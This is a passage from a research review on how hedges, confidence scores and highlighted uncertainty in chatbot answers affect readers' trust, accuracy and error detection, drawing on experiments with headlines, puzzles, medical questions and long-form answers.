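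Some of the disagreement may come from treating trust as one thing. *How message appeals and prior product use influence information processing, risk perceptions* (VanDyke, Lee and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which scientists who disclosed a flaw seemed less expert but more honest and well-meaning. Overall trust would then rise or fall depending on which quality matters more to the reader. In the paper's own experiment on advertisements for genetic tests, hedging tended to increase trust in the message among people who had already taken such a test.

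Chatbots may benefit less from hedging than scientists do. Scientists who point out weaknesses in their own studies seem honest because they give up some prestige by doing so. Readers may not think a chatbot has any prestige to lose, and they may care more about whether it knows the answer than whether it means well. In that case, hedging would make a chatbot seem less expert and bring it little benefit. None of the experiments on science news tested this.

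### Doubt in words and in numbers

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, measured trust in a figure separately from trust in its source. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, participants read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. The text on unemployment said an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work. One group saw only this figure. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

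The researchers then combined the results of all four experiments. The table gives each format's effect compared with the figure alone, in standard deviations.

| | Doubt in words | Doubt as a range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.88 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Trust in the source | −0.21 | −0.03 |

Every effect was significant except that of a range on trust in the source. Words lowered trust in both the figure and its source more than numbers did, probably partly because they conveyed more doubt. The range extended only about 5% either side of the estimate, while "somewhat higher or lower" gave no limits. Greater doubt may not fully explain the difference, since words made the figure seem about twice as uncertain as the range did but lowered trust in it nearly four times as much.

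Readers paid little attention to how much uncertainty there was. In the second experiment, the figure didn't seem significantly more uncertain when the range was twice as wide, or when the text said "a lot" instead of "somewhat". In the third and fourth, adding a mild hedge ("estimated" or "around") to a figure didn't make it seem less certain to readers, so it didn't lower their trust either. This supports the view that readers pass over hedges.

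The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on the labour market. The article gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain, by 0.19 standard deviations. Neither hedged version affected trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

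This result is more reassuring about ranges than about hedges. The only hedge the BBC readers saw was "estimated", which had not conveyed doubt in the earlier experiments. They did not see the explicit statement of uncertainty that had lowered trust. If a chatbot writes "there is some uncertainty about this", the effects will probably be closer to those in the middle column of the table, which are moderate for the claim and small for the source.

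### Sources that turn out to be wrong

In most of these experiments, participants never found out whether the source was right. Hedging may compare better over a longer period, because a source that sounds sure may lose more trust when it makes a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on this. In one, as described in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, people compared a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. At first, they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

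The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it changed whom people believed about the accident. A mistake can therefore lower belief in a source's other claims, and the effect is larger when the source made the mistake confidently. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people rely on confidence only when they have nothing better to go on. In two further experiments with opposing witnesses, credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence matched their accuracy.

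Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study in which people read a government representative's message about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked and then learned that it worked less well than they had been told. Their trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less if the message had expressed uncertainty.

So hedges could protect belief in the correct parts of an answer. Suppose hedging an error lowers belief in each plain claim by 3 points. Suppose also that catching the error lowers that belief by 20 points if the chatbot stated the error plainly, but by only a further 5 if it hedged. Hedging then preserves more belief on average if readers have more than a one-in-five chance of catching the error (3 ÷ (20 − 5)).

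That may be optimistic for a single answer. Tenney and colleagues told participants about the mistakes, whereas chatbot users have to find them. Li and Aral's participants didn't react to broken links, even though they could have clicked on them. But people who use a chatbot every day have many chances to notice an error, so the protection should matter more for them.

### Belief in the unhedged claims

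Almost none of these studies measured spillover, in which a hedge on one claim lowers trust in the unhedged claims around it. This is different from lower trust in the source or lower belief in the hedged claim. Conley and colleagues' students rated a witness, and Price and Stone's rated advisers. Li and Aral's participants rated whole answers, so an effect on the highlighted claims alone could explain the results.

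Van der Bles and colleagues came closer to testing this view. In their third and fourth experiments, they also asked how much people trusted government statistics in general, and found that expressing doubt about one figure had no significant effect. In the fourth, they also asked how much people trusted the news article as a whole. The explicit statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the figure by 0.62 points and trust in the article by 0.38 points. The drop for the article narrowly missed significance, and some drop was likely because the article contained the doubtful figure.

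The BBC experiment could have measured spillover directly, but its survey had to be short and covered only the unemployment rate. The sentence that gave that rate also included an unhedged figure, a fall of 56,000 in the number of people in work. Asking readers how much they trusted the second figure would have shown whether doubt about the first had spread.

Kim and colleagues' experiment does allow a comparison. Agreement with unhedged answers was slightly higher when other answers had impersonal hedges and slightly lower when they had first-person hedges. The rise, if it is real, is what Grice's account predicts, because if a source hedges when it is unsure, the absence of a hedge is evidence that it is sure.

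In the earlier example, a reader who understood the hedges perfectly would believe the plain claims more because of them. Without hedges, all 40 claims look alike, and 82.5% of them are true. With hedges, the reader can identify the 30 plain claims, 90% of which are true, so belief in them should rise by 7.5 percentage points. It should fall only if the reader started out too trusting. Someone who assumed that 95% of the chatbot's claims were true should lower that estimate to 90% for the plain ones.

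This reasoning fails if the chatbot hedges at random, so whether spillover helps or harms readers depends on which claims the chatbot hedges. An experiment with puzzles, discussed in the next section, measured spillover directly.

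## Whether the hedges fall on the claims that are wrong

Discounting hedged claims helps readers only if those claims are false more often than the plain ones. If a system hedges its true and false claims equally often, how readers respond to the hedges makes no difference. If it hedges its true claims more often, the readers who take hedges most seriously do worst. In Kim and colleagues' study, randomly placed hedges still made people more accurate, but those people could look up the answers. Readers who can't look them up depend on the hedges falling on the false claims.

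### A puzzle with an unreliable partner

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared well-placed hedges with badly placed ones. It used recordings of a game in which a person and an AI system (GPT-4.1) recreated a pattern of four pieces. Only the person could see the pattern, and only the AI could see the 24 available pieces, many of which looked alike. The person described a piece, and the AI placed one and reported back, sometimes just repeating the person's description.

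The researchers showed these recordings to 210 people in the United Kingdom, who judged the AI's moves from the other player's point of view. For each move, they rated how likely the AI was to have chosen the right piece and how confident it sounded. They then accepted the move or chose another response, such as asking the AI to undo it. The AI had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

One group saw the AI's original messages. A second group also saw a precise description of the piece the AI had placed. Two more groups saw the same descriptions, with a hedge added to some of them. For one of these groups, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which required knowing the answers. For the other, they hedged the moves on which GPT-4.1's uncertainty was above a set level, which they measured by separately asking the model how likely each of the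 24 pieces was to be the right one. The last group saw the original messages and the board.

| | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Discrimination (points) | How confident the AI sounded (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original messages | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 | 85.5 |
| With descriptions | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 | 85.7 |
| Descriptions, hedges on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 | 58.5 |
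| Descriptions, hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 | 56.6 |
| Original messages and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 | 83.3 |

People who saw only the original messages couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones, and they accepted 78% of the wrong ones. The descriptions alone lowered this to 57%, because people could compare the piece with what the other player had asked for. Adding well-placed hedges lowered it to 36%. The hedges therefore accounted for only half of the total fall, and their effect was only just significant (p = 0.049). Acceptance of right moves did not fall significantly. With these hedges, people did about as well as those who could see the board.

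The experiment also shows that people can notice a hedge without believing the claim much less. When the researchers hedged a wrong move, people rated the AI as 50 points less confident than others did when they saw the same move unhedged (36 against 86). But they rated the move as only 17 points less likely to be right (46 against 63). None of the hedged moves were right and roughly half of the others were, so a discount of about 50 points was warranted, and people applied about a third of it. They had no way of knowing how reliable the hedges were, so they had reason to be cautious about relying on them. The result supports the view that readers discount hedged claims, but it still counts against the strongest version of that view, in which they discount them by the right amount.

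The model's own uncertainty was a poor guide to where the hedges should go. Of the 42 moves selected this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all the moves were wrong, hedging at random would have worked almost as well. People took these hedges seriously too, and the AI sounded just as unsure. But people accepted half of the wrong moves, and they were worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than with the descriptions alone.

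The hedges seem to have done the most harm when the moves were right. The table compares judgments of the moves that the researchers hedged with judgments of the same moves by people who saw only descriptions.

| Hedged moves | Accepted without the hedge | Accepted with the hedge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong moves, hedged by researchers who knew the answers | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong moves, hedged where the model was unsure | 57% | 41% |
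| Right moves, hedged where the model was unsure | 87% | 49% |

Acceptance fell more for the right moves than for the wrong ones. The descriptions may already have made people doubt many of the wrong moves, so hedging those moves had less effect. The right moves matched their descriptions, so the hedge was people's only reason to reject them. If the same thing happens with chatbots, a misplaced hedge does the most harm on claims that readers would have judged correctly without it.

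But the figures for right moves come from only 13 moves, and Poelitz and colleagues present them as descriptive, without a significance test. The overall drop in discrimination compared with the descriptions alone was not significant (p = 0.14), so the experiment doesn't establish that the model's own hedges were worse than none. They were much less useful than well-placed hedges, with discrimination 27 points lower, a significant difference.

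Participants were also judging recordings, so they never saw how the AI would have responded to their doubts. The messages averaged under 40 words and concerned a single move, which makes a hedge hard to miss. The AI was wrong 64% of the time, and few people would keep using a chatbot with that error rate.

### Moves and headlines without a warning

This experiment also measured spillover, because people who saw hedges and people who saw only descriptions judged the same unhedged moves.

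| Unhedged moves | Accepted when no moves had hedges | Accepted when other moves had hedges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong moves, well-placed hedges elsewhere | 51% | 37% |
| Right moves, well-placed hedges elsewhere | 79% | 74% |
| Wrong moves, model's own hedges elsewhere | 56% | 62% |
| Right moves, model's own hedges elsewhere | 69% | 72% |

If hedges lower trust in the correct content around them, people should have accepted fewer of the unhedged right moves. Acceptance fell by 5 points in one case and rose by 3 in the other, and neither change was significant. The AI did sound 8 to 15 points less confident on the unhedged moves when it had hedged others. So hedges may affect how a whole conversation sounds without much changing whether people believe the unhedged claims.

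The unhedged wrong moves are relevant to a different worry, that readers will take a missing hedge as a sign that a claim is true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found a similar problem with fact-checkers' labels on news headlines. When fact-checkers label only some false headlines, readers may assume that the unlabeled ones have been verified.

When fact-checkers label some false headlines, readers can reasonably infer that the unlabeled ones are more likely to be true. Suppose that half of all headlines are false and that fact-checkers label half of the false ones and none of the true ones. Out of 100 headlines, 25 get a label. Of the other 75, 50 are true, so a headline without a label has a 67% chance of being true instead of 50%. Pennycook and colleagues show that the chance rises whatever the starting numbers are. The inference is right on average,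 but it makes readers more likely to believe the 25 false headlines that the fact-checkers missed.

In the first study, 5,271 Americans each rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some saw six of the false headlines with the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time. In the second study, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Some saw 12 of 16 false headlines stamped "FALSE" in red.

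| | No labels | Some false headlines labelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy rating (0 to 1): labelled false headlines | – | 0.187 |
| Average accuracy rating (0 to 1): unlabelled false headlines | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| Average accuracy rating (0 to 1): true headlines | 0.530 | 0.542 |
| Would share: labelled false headlines | – | 16.1% |
| Would share: unlabelled false headlines | 29.8% | 36.2% |
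| Would share: true headlines | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The effect in the first study was tiny, at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the label itself lowered ratings by only about 0.03. When asked, 21.5% of participants said they thought the unlabelled headlines had passed a check. The effect was larger in the second study, where the stamp was hard to miss and the instructions explained it.

The labels were still useful overall. In the second study, without labels, people were 11 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones. With labels, the gap was 23 points, even counting the false headlines that had no stamp. An implied truth effect therefore reduces the benefit of warnings that catch only some errors, but doesn't eliminate it.

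The puzzle experiment gives no clear support for such an effect with hedges. Acceptance of unhedged wrong moves rose from 56% to 62% in one group, consistent with the effect, but fell from 51% to 37% in the other. Well-placed hedges may have made people suspicious enough to look harder at the other descriptions. The differences may also be noise, since each group had only about 42 people. The study was far too small to detect an effect as slight as the one on accuracy ratings of headlines.

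Labelling true headlines as well removed the problem. When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped 12 of the 16 true headlines "TRUE", people were slightly less willing to share unlabelled headlines than people who saw no labels at all. In the example of 100 headlines, labelling half of the true ones leaves 25 true and 25 false without a label, so an unlabelled headline again has a 50% chance of being true. A chatbot could do something similar by marking the claims it had checked against a source.

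### How well models' hedges match their errors

How useful hedges are depends on how often models put them on false claims. Tao, Yeh and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that many models get wrong. They had people rate how confident various answers sounded, then used the ratings to train a small program that can rate any wording. The table gives the chance that a right answer sounded more confident than a wrong one. A model that hedged at random or never hedged would score 50%.

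| Model | Asked the question only | Also told to hedge when unsure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76% | 81% |
| GPT-5-nano | 69% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 57% |

Instructing the models to hedge improved every model's score, so their earlier answers had left out some available information about their errors. GPT-5's verbal hedges still conveyed little of this information, but it scored 72% when asked for a percentage instead. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 82% with hedges and 49% with percentages.

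These scores overstate how well the hedges match the errors. The researchers counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so a model could score well by declining the hardest questions. Scores also varied with the kind of question. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 81% to 60% on NQ-Open, a set of easier questions, even with the instruction to hedge.

All of these models date from 2025, but Poelitz and colleagues found similar limits in GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. They replayed moments from the puzzle game to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The models hedged unprompted in less than 1% of turns. The researchers then calculated that if each model hedged whenever its uncertainty was above its own median, it would hedge 57–68% of its wrong moves but also 41–48% of its right ones. The gap between these shares, which limits how well a reader could tell wrong moves from right ones by such hedges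 alone, ranged from 11 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether it saw the pieces as images or text.

The models' uncertainty reflected some causes of error better than others. When the instructions became vaguer, errors and uncertainty both rose. But when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% while uncertainty hardly changed. The models tended to choose a single wrong piece with nearly as much confidence as they'd had in the right one. A chatbot that confuses two court cases with similar names might be just as confident in the wrong case, and so state the error without a hedge.

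Readers can seemingly learn even less from which hedge a model uses than from whether it hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They asked a model each question repeatedly and measured its confidence in a sentence as the share of its other answers that didn't contradict it. They could then compare the average confidence behind each hedge across hedges and subjects.

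A model's hedges mostly stood for similar levels of confidence, so a reader would learn little from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly". Models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across sets of questions, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and plain statements. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between rankings was 0.86 with plain statements included and 0.39 without them. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27, though for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B it stayed the same. Larger models' hedges tended to fall into several distinct levels of confidence, but those levels were close together.

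The same hedge also meant different things in different subjects. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences to within 11 points on the same set of questions, but only to within 26 points on a different set. In several models, including GPT-5, hedges tended to express more confidence on question sets the model found easier. But Liu and Cohan measured how confident the models were, not whether their claims were true. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as confident, so its hedges can match its confidence perfectly and still be missing from false claims.

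Percentages are not a reliable alternative to hedges. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* tested 23 small and medium-sized open models in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, hedges were better calibrated than the percentages the models stated, but worse than the probabilities the models assigned internally to each option. When some of the models had to write their own answers, hedges did better than internal probabilities, but their calibration error was still very large, at 49 points compared with 54. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages, though the difference between English and French was not significant.

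Developers can match hedges more closely to how likely an answer is to be correct by rewriting answers after the model produces them. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, generated 20 answers to each question and measured how many agreed. They used questions with known answers to convert that agreement into a realistic probability that the answer was correct. A program then looked up hedges that conveyed roughly that probability, and a language model rewrote the answer with them. On three sets of questions, this reduced calibration error by 45–59%, averaged over five open models including Gemma 4 31B. It worked better than just telling the models to hedge.

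Better calibration doesn't always mean better discrimination, though. A model that is right 60% of the time could be perfectly calibrated by hedging every answer to sound 60% likely, but readers couldn't use its hedges to decide which answers to reject. The conversion step in Yeh and colleagues' method normally doesn't change how the answers rank by certainty, so any improvement in which answers get the strongest hedges must come from comparing the 20 answers, which takes a lot of computation. The researchers also used language models instead of people to judge how confident the rewritten answers sounded.

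### Whether readers learn what a system's hedges are worth

Regular users might learn to correct for a chatbot's habits. Someone who notices that the claims it marks "probably" are nearly always right can start to ignore the word. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people learn this way when an AI states its confidence as a percentage. They gave 200 people 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They decided whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

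The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence was reasonable, too high, too low or reversed, depending on the group. When it was reversed, low confidence meant the AI was probably right. The table gives the share of the AI's answers that participants judged correctly.

| The AI's confidence | First 10 answers | Last 10 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
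| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence that was consistently too high or too low, and eventually did as well as the group whose AI had reasonable confidence. They had much more trouble with reversed confidence. In that group, 44% were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 answers, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. A chatbot would resemble the reversed AI if it hedged well-established medical advice out of caution but stated invented references without hedging.

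Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with a simple equation:

log-odds that the AI is right = *b* + *w* × log-odds of its stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Here *b* is a person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. After each answer, people adjust both in proportion to how surprised they are. On average, *b* started at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69, which means a person treats a stated 80% as about 83% but a stated 20% as about 41%. So at first, people believed high confidence nearly as stated and didn't discount low confidence enough, much like the participants in the puzzle experiment.

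With practice, *w* rose to almost 3 in every group except the reversed one, so people in those groups responded much more strongly to differences in confidence. In the group with the overconfident AI, *b* also fell to −1.9. By the end, participants in that group treated a stated 50% as about 13%, compared with 65% at the start.

However, the AI's confidence was an unusually good clue to whether its answers were right. Someone who used it perfectly would have judged 97% of the answers correctly. The AI's confidence would score over 99% on the measure that Tao and colleagues used, compared with 82% for the best hedges in their table. People would probably learn more slowly from weaker signals, and more slowly still from words, which they already interpret in different ways.

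People also find it harder to adjust when a system's confidence is misleading only briefly. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered a question correctly. They saw its stated confidence before each bet and the result afterwards. The questions were fictional, so nobody could look up the answers. For one group, the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide on all 60 questions. Another group saw the same pattern, except for five wrong answers that the AI gave with high confidence after the first 10 questions.

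After those five answers, people in the second group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the first group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors. After five or more, people's judgments of whether the AI was right had largely recovered by the last 20 questions (84–90% correct, compared with 92% without any errors), but they were still reluctant to rely on it, betting 1 to 1.5 cents less.

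Unnecessary doubt also reduced earnings. A third group saw five right answers given with low confidence instead of the five confident errors. Their bets fell less, but they later earned only 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for the group that saw confident errors and 5.2 for the group that saw neither. A chatbot that hedges many true claims may therefore keep its users' trust but still lead them to make worse decisions.

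These games gave people much better conditions for learning than a chatbot does. Players learned the right answer within seconds every time, whereas chatbot users often never find out. The games also used only one kind of question. Liu and Cohan found that a hedge can stand for different levels of confidence in different subjects, so someone who learns from cooking questions that they can safely ignore a chatbot's "probably" may be wrong to ignore it in an answer about medicines.

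## What changes when the answer is long

Most of the AI answers in the experiments so far were only a few sentences long. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) used AI-written biographies that averaged 154 words. That is still short for a chatbot answer, but each biography contained an average of 34 factual claims, or between four and five per sentence. A hedge in the middle of one could apply to any of several claims, and other claims may depend on the doubtful one.

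### A passage with two hedges

This passage, from an invented answer about the history of a town, has only two hedges:

> Thomas Hale, who trained in Edinburgh, probably built Aldermere's iron bridge in 1794. That makes it six years older than the bridge at Stoke. A flood may have cracked its eastern arch in 1822 and forced the council to close it. The closure ruined the town's cattle market, which never reopened.

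"Probably" could express doubt about the builder, the date, or both. A speaker could show which by stressing "Hale" or "1794", but a reader has to guess.

The second sentence has no hedge, but it cannot be more certain than the date in the first. The last sentence is even less certain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the council closed the bridge and, if it did, an 80% chance that this ruined the market. The claim about the market then has a 40% chance of being true (0.5 × 0.8), lower than the hedged claim it depends on. A reader who believed plain statements more than hedged ones would wrongly trust the claim about the market more than the claim about the closure. The words "the closure" make this mistake easier, because they present the closure as a fact when the previous sentence left it open.

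A chatbot could avoid the problem by repeating the hedge wherever it matters, as in "If the council did close the bridge, this may have ruined the cattle market." But a long answer would then have a hedge in nearly every sentence, and readers would struggle to tell the original doubts from those that follow from them.

Unclear scope can also make hedges less informative, even when the chatbot hedges exactly the right claims. Suppose an answer has eight sentences with four claims each, and five of the 32 claims are false, each in a different sentence. If the chatbot hedges only those five and readers know which ones it means, all the hedged claims are false and all the plain ones are true, so the warranted discount is 100 points. If readers instead take each hedge to cover its whole sentence, they will treat 20 claims as hedged, and 15 of those are true. The warranted discount is then 25 points,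 because 75% of the claims they treat as hedged are true, compared with all of the plain ones. Readers who apply that discount will doubt the 15 true claims along with the 5 false ones.

### How readers locate doubt

*U-Lens* reports two small studies of how people find the doubtful parts of a long answer. In the first, 12 people who used language models daily each read a biography, an account of a historical event and a scientific explanation, all written by a small open model. They highlighted anything that seemed uncertain and explained why.

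Some readers doubted a single date, and others a sentence or a whole section. One accepted that a man might have Italian ancestry and might have grown up in San Francisco, but wondered whether the combination was right. The same reader noticed that a text dated the first detection of something to 1968 after saying that people had observed it in 1054. Readers often hesitated over how much text to highlight, and one was "not sure whether I was actually uncertain" about a passage.

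Both vague wording and precise names and dates made these readers suspicious. Those who knew little about a subject tended to have general doubts without doubting any particular claim. Hedges on single claims should help such readers most, provided it is clear which claim each hedge covers.

The second study compared two ways of marking doubt. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 prepared AI-written answers for a teammate to use, and could check only five points in each. In one answer, every sentence had a label rating its support as low, medium or high. In the other, a system highlighted particular words, sentences or relations between claims, ranked them by how doubtful they were, and explained what might be wrong.

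People used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on points that contained no error when they had sentence labels, compared with 0.13 when they had ranked cues. They also finished faster with ranked cues, in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgments of the points they checked were correct 72.5% of the time with ranked cues and 62.5% with labels, but this difference was not significant.

Participants complained that the labels marked too many sentences and didn't show which part of a sentence was in doubt. One asked, "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" A "probably" at the start of a sentence with four claims can leave readers similarly unsure which claims it covers.

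However, the precise cues had a drawback. Six participants worried that they would read in fragments or lose track of the answer as a whole, and one admitted not reading the unmarked parts carefully. Another said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". This resembles the implied truth effect that Pennycook and colleagues found with headlines. These readers gave the text around the marked claims too little scrutiny, which is the opposite of what the third view predicts.

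The study can't show how much of the benefit came from the ranking, because the system also explained each doubt and suggested how to check it. The study also had no group that worked without cues. The ranking may have looked more accurate than it was, because GPT-5.4 both supplied the labels the researchers used to train it and helped identify the errors in the study's answers, though a researcher verified those errors by hand.

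### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a larger experiment that varied how much text each cue covered. The researchers based their procedure on Kim and colleagues' experiment and asked 192 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong, with links to sources and a search panel.

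One group saw no cues, and a second saw a bar with a percentage showing the whole answer's uncertainty. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw a red background behind uncertain words, darker for greater uncertainty. The table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical models, and an asterisk marks a significant difference from the group without cues. I calculated the discrimination row from the two rows above it.

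| | No cues | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Discrimination (points) | 31.0 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 31.3 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Gave the correct answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

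No format improved accuracy. Word-level cues raised agreement by about 6 points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people accepted more answers without getting better at choosing which ones to accept. The score for the whole answer seems to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much agreement depended on whether the AI was right.

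Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking words as uncertain made people agree more because it reassured them. If only a few words in an answer are red, readers may assume that the system has vetted the rest. They would be wrong to assume that here, because the uncertainty estimates were often overconfident. The researchers deliberately left the estimates uncorrected to match what current systems would show. Some participants found the red words a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called them "visual noise".

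Step-level cues affected checking more than agreement. With the cues, people clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without them, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers suggest that people examined the diagram instead of outside sources. The drop in searching may have done little harm, because it seems to have come mainly on questions the AI got right. People with cues searched on 16% of those questions and on 34% of the ones it got wrong, the same as the overall rate without cues.

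These results don't transfer directly to hedges, because the cues were scores and colours, and a percentage next to an argument is much harder to overlook than "may". The formats also differed in ways other than how much text each cue covered. The word-level colours came from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, while the other two formats used percentages the model stated when asked. A diagram of arguments for and against a claim also gives readers something to think about besides how uncertain the claim is.

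### Colours that helped people catch errors

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, got a much better result from coloured text. They asked 120 people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. Participants could use a search tool based on GPT-3. One group saw plain answers. For a second group, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the same red highlights, plus green highlights on the other measurements.

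The first two choices were easy, and all three groups did well. For the third choice, the tool's first answer was often wrong. The right vehicle was chosen by 26% of people who saw plain answers, 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours.

The highlights worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who saw highlights and began by asking for a full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question in the second task, where the first answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 did in the third. Of the 19 people who saw plain answers and began the same way, only 2 followed up in either task, and all 19 made the wrong choice in the third.

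The highlights had advantages in this experiment that they lacked in the medical one. The tool coloured only the measurements, which people needed for their decision, so a red number was easy to spot and obviously relevant. In the medical experiment, any word could be red, including words that had no bearing on the answer.

The red highlights also tended to fall on errors by design. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements before every query except the first one in the third task. Its answers were therefore usually correct and high in confidence, and its confidence dropped when it was likely to be wrong. Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle experiment showed that well-placed warnings help readers much more than a model's ordinary uncertainty does.

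Finally, people who doubted a number could easily replace it by asking the tool again, because by then it had the correct measurements. Someone who doubted a medical answer had to find and understand a better source. One participant in that experiment reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

Even with these advantages, about half of the people who saw colours and began with a full comparison asked no useful follow-up question in the third task. There was little sign, however, that the warnings damaged trust in the tool. People rated its reliability 4.1 out of 5 with plain answers, 3.8 with red highlights and 4.0 with both colours, and neither highlighted version differed significantly from plain answers.

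### Training models to hedge in long answers

Many methods for measuring a model's uncertainty, including Yeh and colleagues', compare several answers to the same question. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) explains why this is harder for long answers. One answer may split a claim in two, and another may merge it with a different claim or restate it later, so a program must match the claims before comparing them. The probability a model assigns to a passage also depends on its length and phrasing, which makes it a poor measure of whether the content is true.

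Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to hedge throughout a paragraph. The model first wrote several paragraphs on the same topic. Another model then summarised them in one paragraph, hedging each claim according to how often it had appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, for instance, the summary should express about 90% confidence in that answer. The researchers then trained the first model to write paragraphs like these summaries.

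In the second stage, a simulated reader used each paragraph to answer a related question, giving a probability to each possible answer. The model being trained received this reward:

reward = log(probability the reader gave to the correct answer)

The reward is −0.1 if the reader gave the correct answer a probability of 90%, −0.7 for 50% and −2.3 for 10%. Raising that probability from 50% to 90% gains 0.6, while lowering it from 50% to 10% loses 1.6. A model therefore does badly if it misleads readers with confident errors or hedges all its correct claims.

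Band and colleagues also tested the hedged paragraphs on people, who answered one trivia question per paragraph. They compared these paragraphs with ones from a version of the model they had trained to be accurate but not to hedge. Readers were right about 60% of the time with either kind, but their confidence matched their accuracy much better when they read the hedged paragraphs. Their calibration error was 12 points with those and 40 with the plain ones.

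This is good evidence that people can use hedges in a paragraph full of them. But the instructions probably exaggerated the improvement, because Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew. An accuracy of 60% and a calibration error of 40 points imply that people who read plain paragraphs were almost 100% confident, and few people trust a chatbot that much. The question was also about the paragraph's main subject, and in the published examples the main claim usually comes first, often with a percentage, as in "a 75% chance it is 'Treasure Island'".

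In one of those examples, a paragraph about tanagers, a family of birds, all seven sentences state a degree of certainty. The paragraph expresses confidence that tanagers live in the Americas, 50% certainty that they are known for their song, and uncertainty about whether they live in forests. Nobody asked the human readers about these lesser claims.

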